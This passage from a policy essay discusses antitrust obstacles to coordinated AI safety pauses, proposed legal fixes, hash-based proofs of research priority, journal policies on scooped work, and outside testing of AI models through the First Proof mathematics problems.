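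Developers already face this problem. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to show there was an agreement, and by Felstead's reasoning a company that slows down entirely on its own does not make one. But a company has to pay to defend itself even if it wins, and if it loses an antitrust case, it can owe three times the damage it caused.

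Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman replied in effect that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both have a point. Many of the useful steps are probably legal already, and Felstead expects courts to uphold most joint testing and incident sharing if anyone challenges them. But a promise among companies to stop training at the same time would be harder to defend in court.

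Congress could solve the problem by adapting two existing laws:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will weigh the benefits of a contract for joint research. Companies that notify the government of their project also owe only the actual damages if they lose. But the act excludes agreements to limit what the partners sell. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.
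- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that warn one another about hacking threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models.

Regulators could act without Congress, which would be faster. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. New guidelines could name the kinds of safety work that the agencies do not intend to challenge. A group of developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

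Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 preferred such guidance to a formal exemption. There is good reason for caution, because companies might agree to a pause even if there were no danger. If the three leading developers agreed to train nothing stronger for six months, they would save the cost of training, none of them could overtake another, and their customers would keep paying for models that would otherwise have lost their lead. An exemption would therefore need an end date and a trigger that the companies do not control.

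Guidance shows companies how the government is likely to act, but it does not stop anyone else from suing, and private subscribers brought the September case. A new administration can also withdraw the guidance. Guidance is probably enough for sharing warnings, where the risk is small, but a company asked to give up months of work in a joint pause would want the protection of a statute.

Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the White House task force, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines before he became chairman of the FTC in 2025. New guidelines therefore seem more plausible, though the task force has so far asked for audits and not for a slower pace.

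A law that applied to every developer would remove the need for developers to agree among themselves. Amodei argued for a federal standard in *The New York Times* in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It would require developers to publish how they test for dangers and what they do about them. Companies could then no longer gain an edge by publishing less than their rivals, but they could comply in full and still race each other.

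No American law or exemption binds Chinese developers. Rugaber and colleagues report that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but Trump has shown little interest in going further while the United States is ahead.

### Proving who was first without publishing

A scientist who fears being scooped can already prove they had a result by a certain date without revealing it. They run the file containing the result through a public formula that produces a short code, called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. An archive records the code and the date. When the scientist later publishes the file, anyone can run the formula again and check that the codes match.

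The French Academy of Sciences has long offered a paper version of this service by accepting sealed envelopes. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent one containing work on random processes. He died that June, and the envelope stayed sealed until 2000. He had anticipated important ideas that Kiyosi Itô and others later developed independently. Doeblin eventually got credit, but other mathematicians couldn't use his work during the 60 years it was sealed.

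A deposit would therefore need an expiry date. If the claim to priority expired after, say, a year, researchers would have time to write a readable paper and a reason to finish it. It would also stop a company with thousands of machine-made proofs from depositing them all and claiming credit whenever somebody else published. The archive could require a complete proof in Lean, so nobody could reserve a problem with a rough idea.

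A deposit probably wouldn't have kept Buckmaster and Alpöge from rushing. It could have shown that they had their Euler proof in late August, but OpenAI never denied that they had it first. They had reason to worry that OpenAI would announce something bigger and make their result look minor, and no archive protects against that. Structural biologists already put their results in a database that records the date and hides the details, yet Hill and Stein found that these biologists still hurried.

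Journals can do more by reducing the penalty for being scooped. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has let scientists submit a study up to six months after someone else publishes the same finding, without counting the overlap against them. Scooped papers receive about a fifth fewer citations, mainly because they are less likely to appear in top journals. If those journals adopt the same policy, the penalty for taking more time should shrink. The policy would probably help less in mathematics, where a second proof adds little.

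Researchers also need to know that an AI company will not learn from their drafts. The simplest rule would be to leave research accounts out of training unless the user agrees, as OpenAI already does by default for its enterprise customers. A company could also tell users on request whether a particular conversation was used in training. The company would lose some useful data by making either promise, and users couldn't verify that it had kept them. An auditor with access to the training records could check without showing the records to anyone else, so it would be sensible to ask the auditors that the companies are about to hire to do this.

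### Letting outsiders ask the questions

First Proof, a mathematics test, shows how outsiders can check a company's claims without learning how it built its model. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians that included Martin Hairer posted ten problems from their unpublished research. They had already solved the problems and posted the answers in encrypted form, to be unlocked about a week later, so AI companies could not look up the solutions and the organisers could not change them afterwards.

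However, the companies ran their models themselves. For some of the problems, OpenAI's staff chose the best of several attempts, which makes it hard to say how the model would have done alone. For the second round, the organisers asked for models they could prompt directly, so that they could count the failures themselves. The companies would not have to reveal their weights, training data or methods.

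Under this arrangement, a company that runs the model on its own computers sees the organisers' questions, so it would have to promise not to keep them or train on them. It could also give the organisers a weaker version than its staff use, unless an auditor confirmed that the two were the same. The test measures mathematical ability rather than danger, but evaluators can use the same method to ask an unreleased model for help with a cyberattack and publish how often it answers, without learning anything a competitor could copy.

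Access to a model is of little use to a university that cannot pay to run it. California's SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing for research, but the provision takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. Even a generous budget of $100 million would equal only about 18 hours of OpenAI's spending on compute. That would still be enough to rerun many of the cheaper mathematical results, which cost perhaps $100 to $1,000 each, but not to repeat the Navier–Stokes effort many times.
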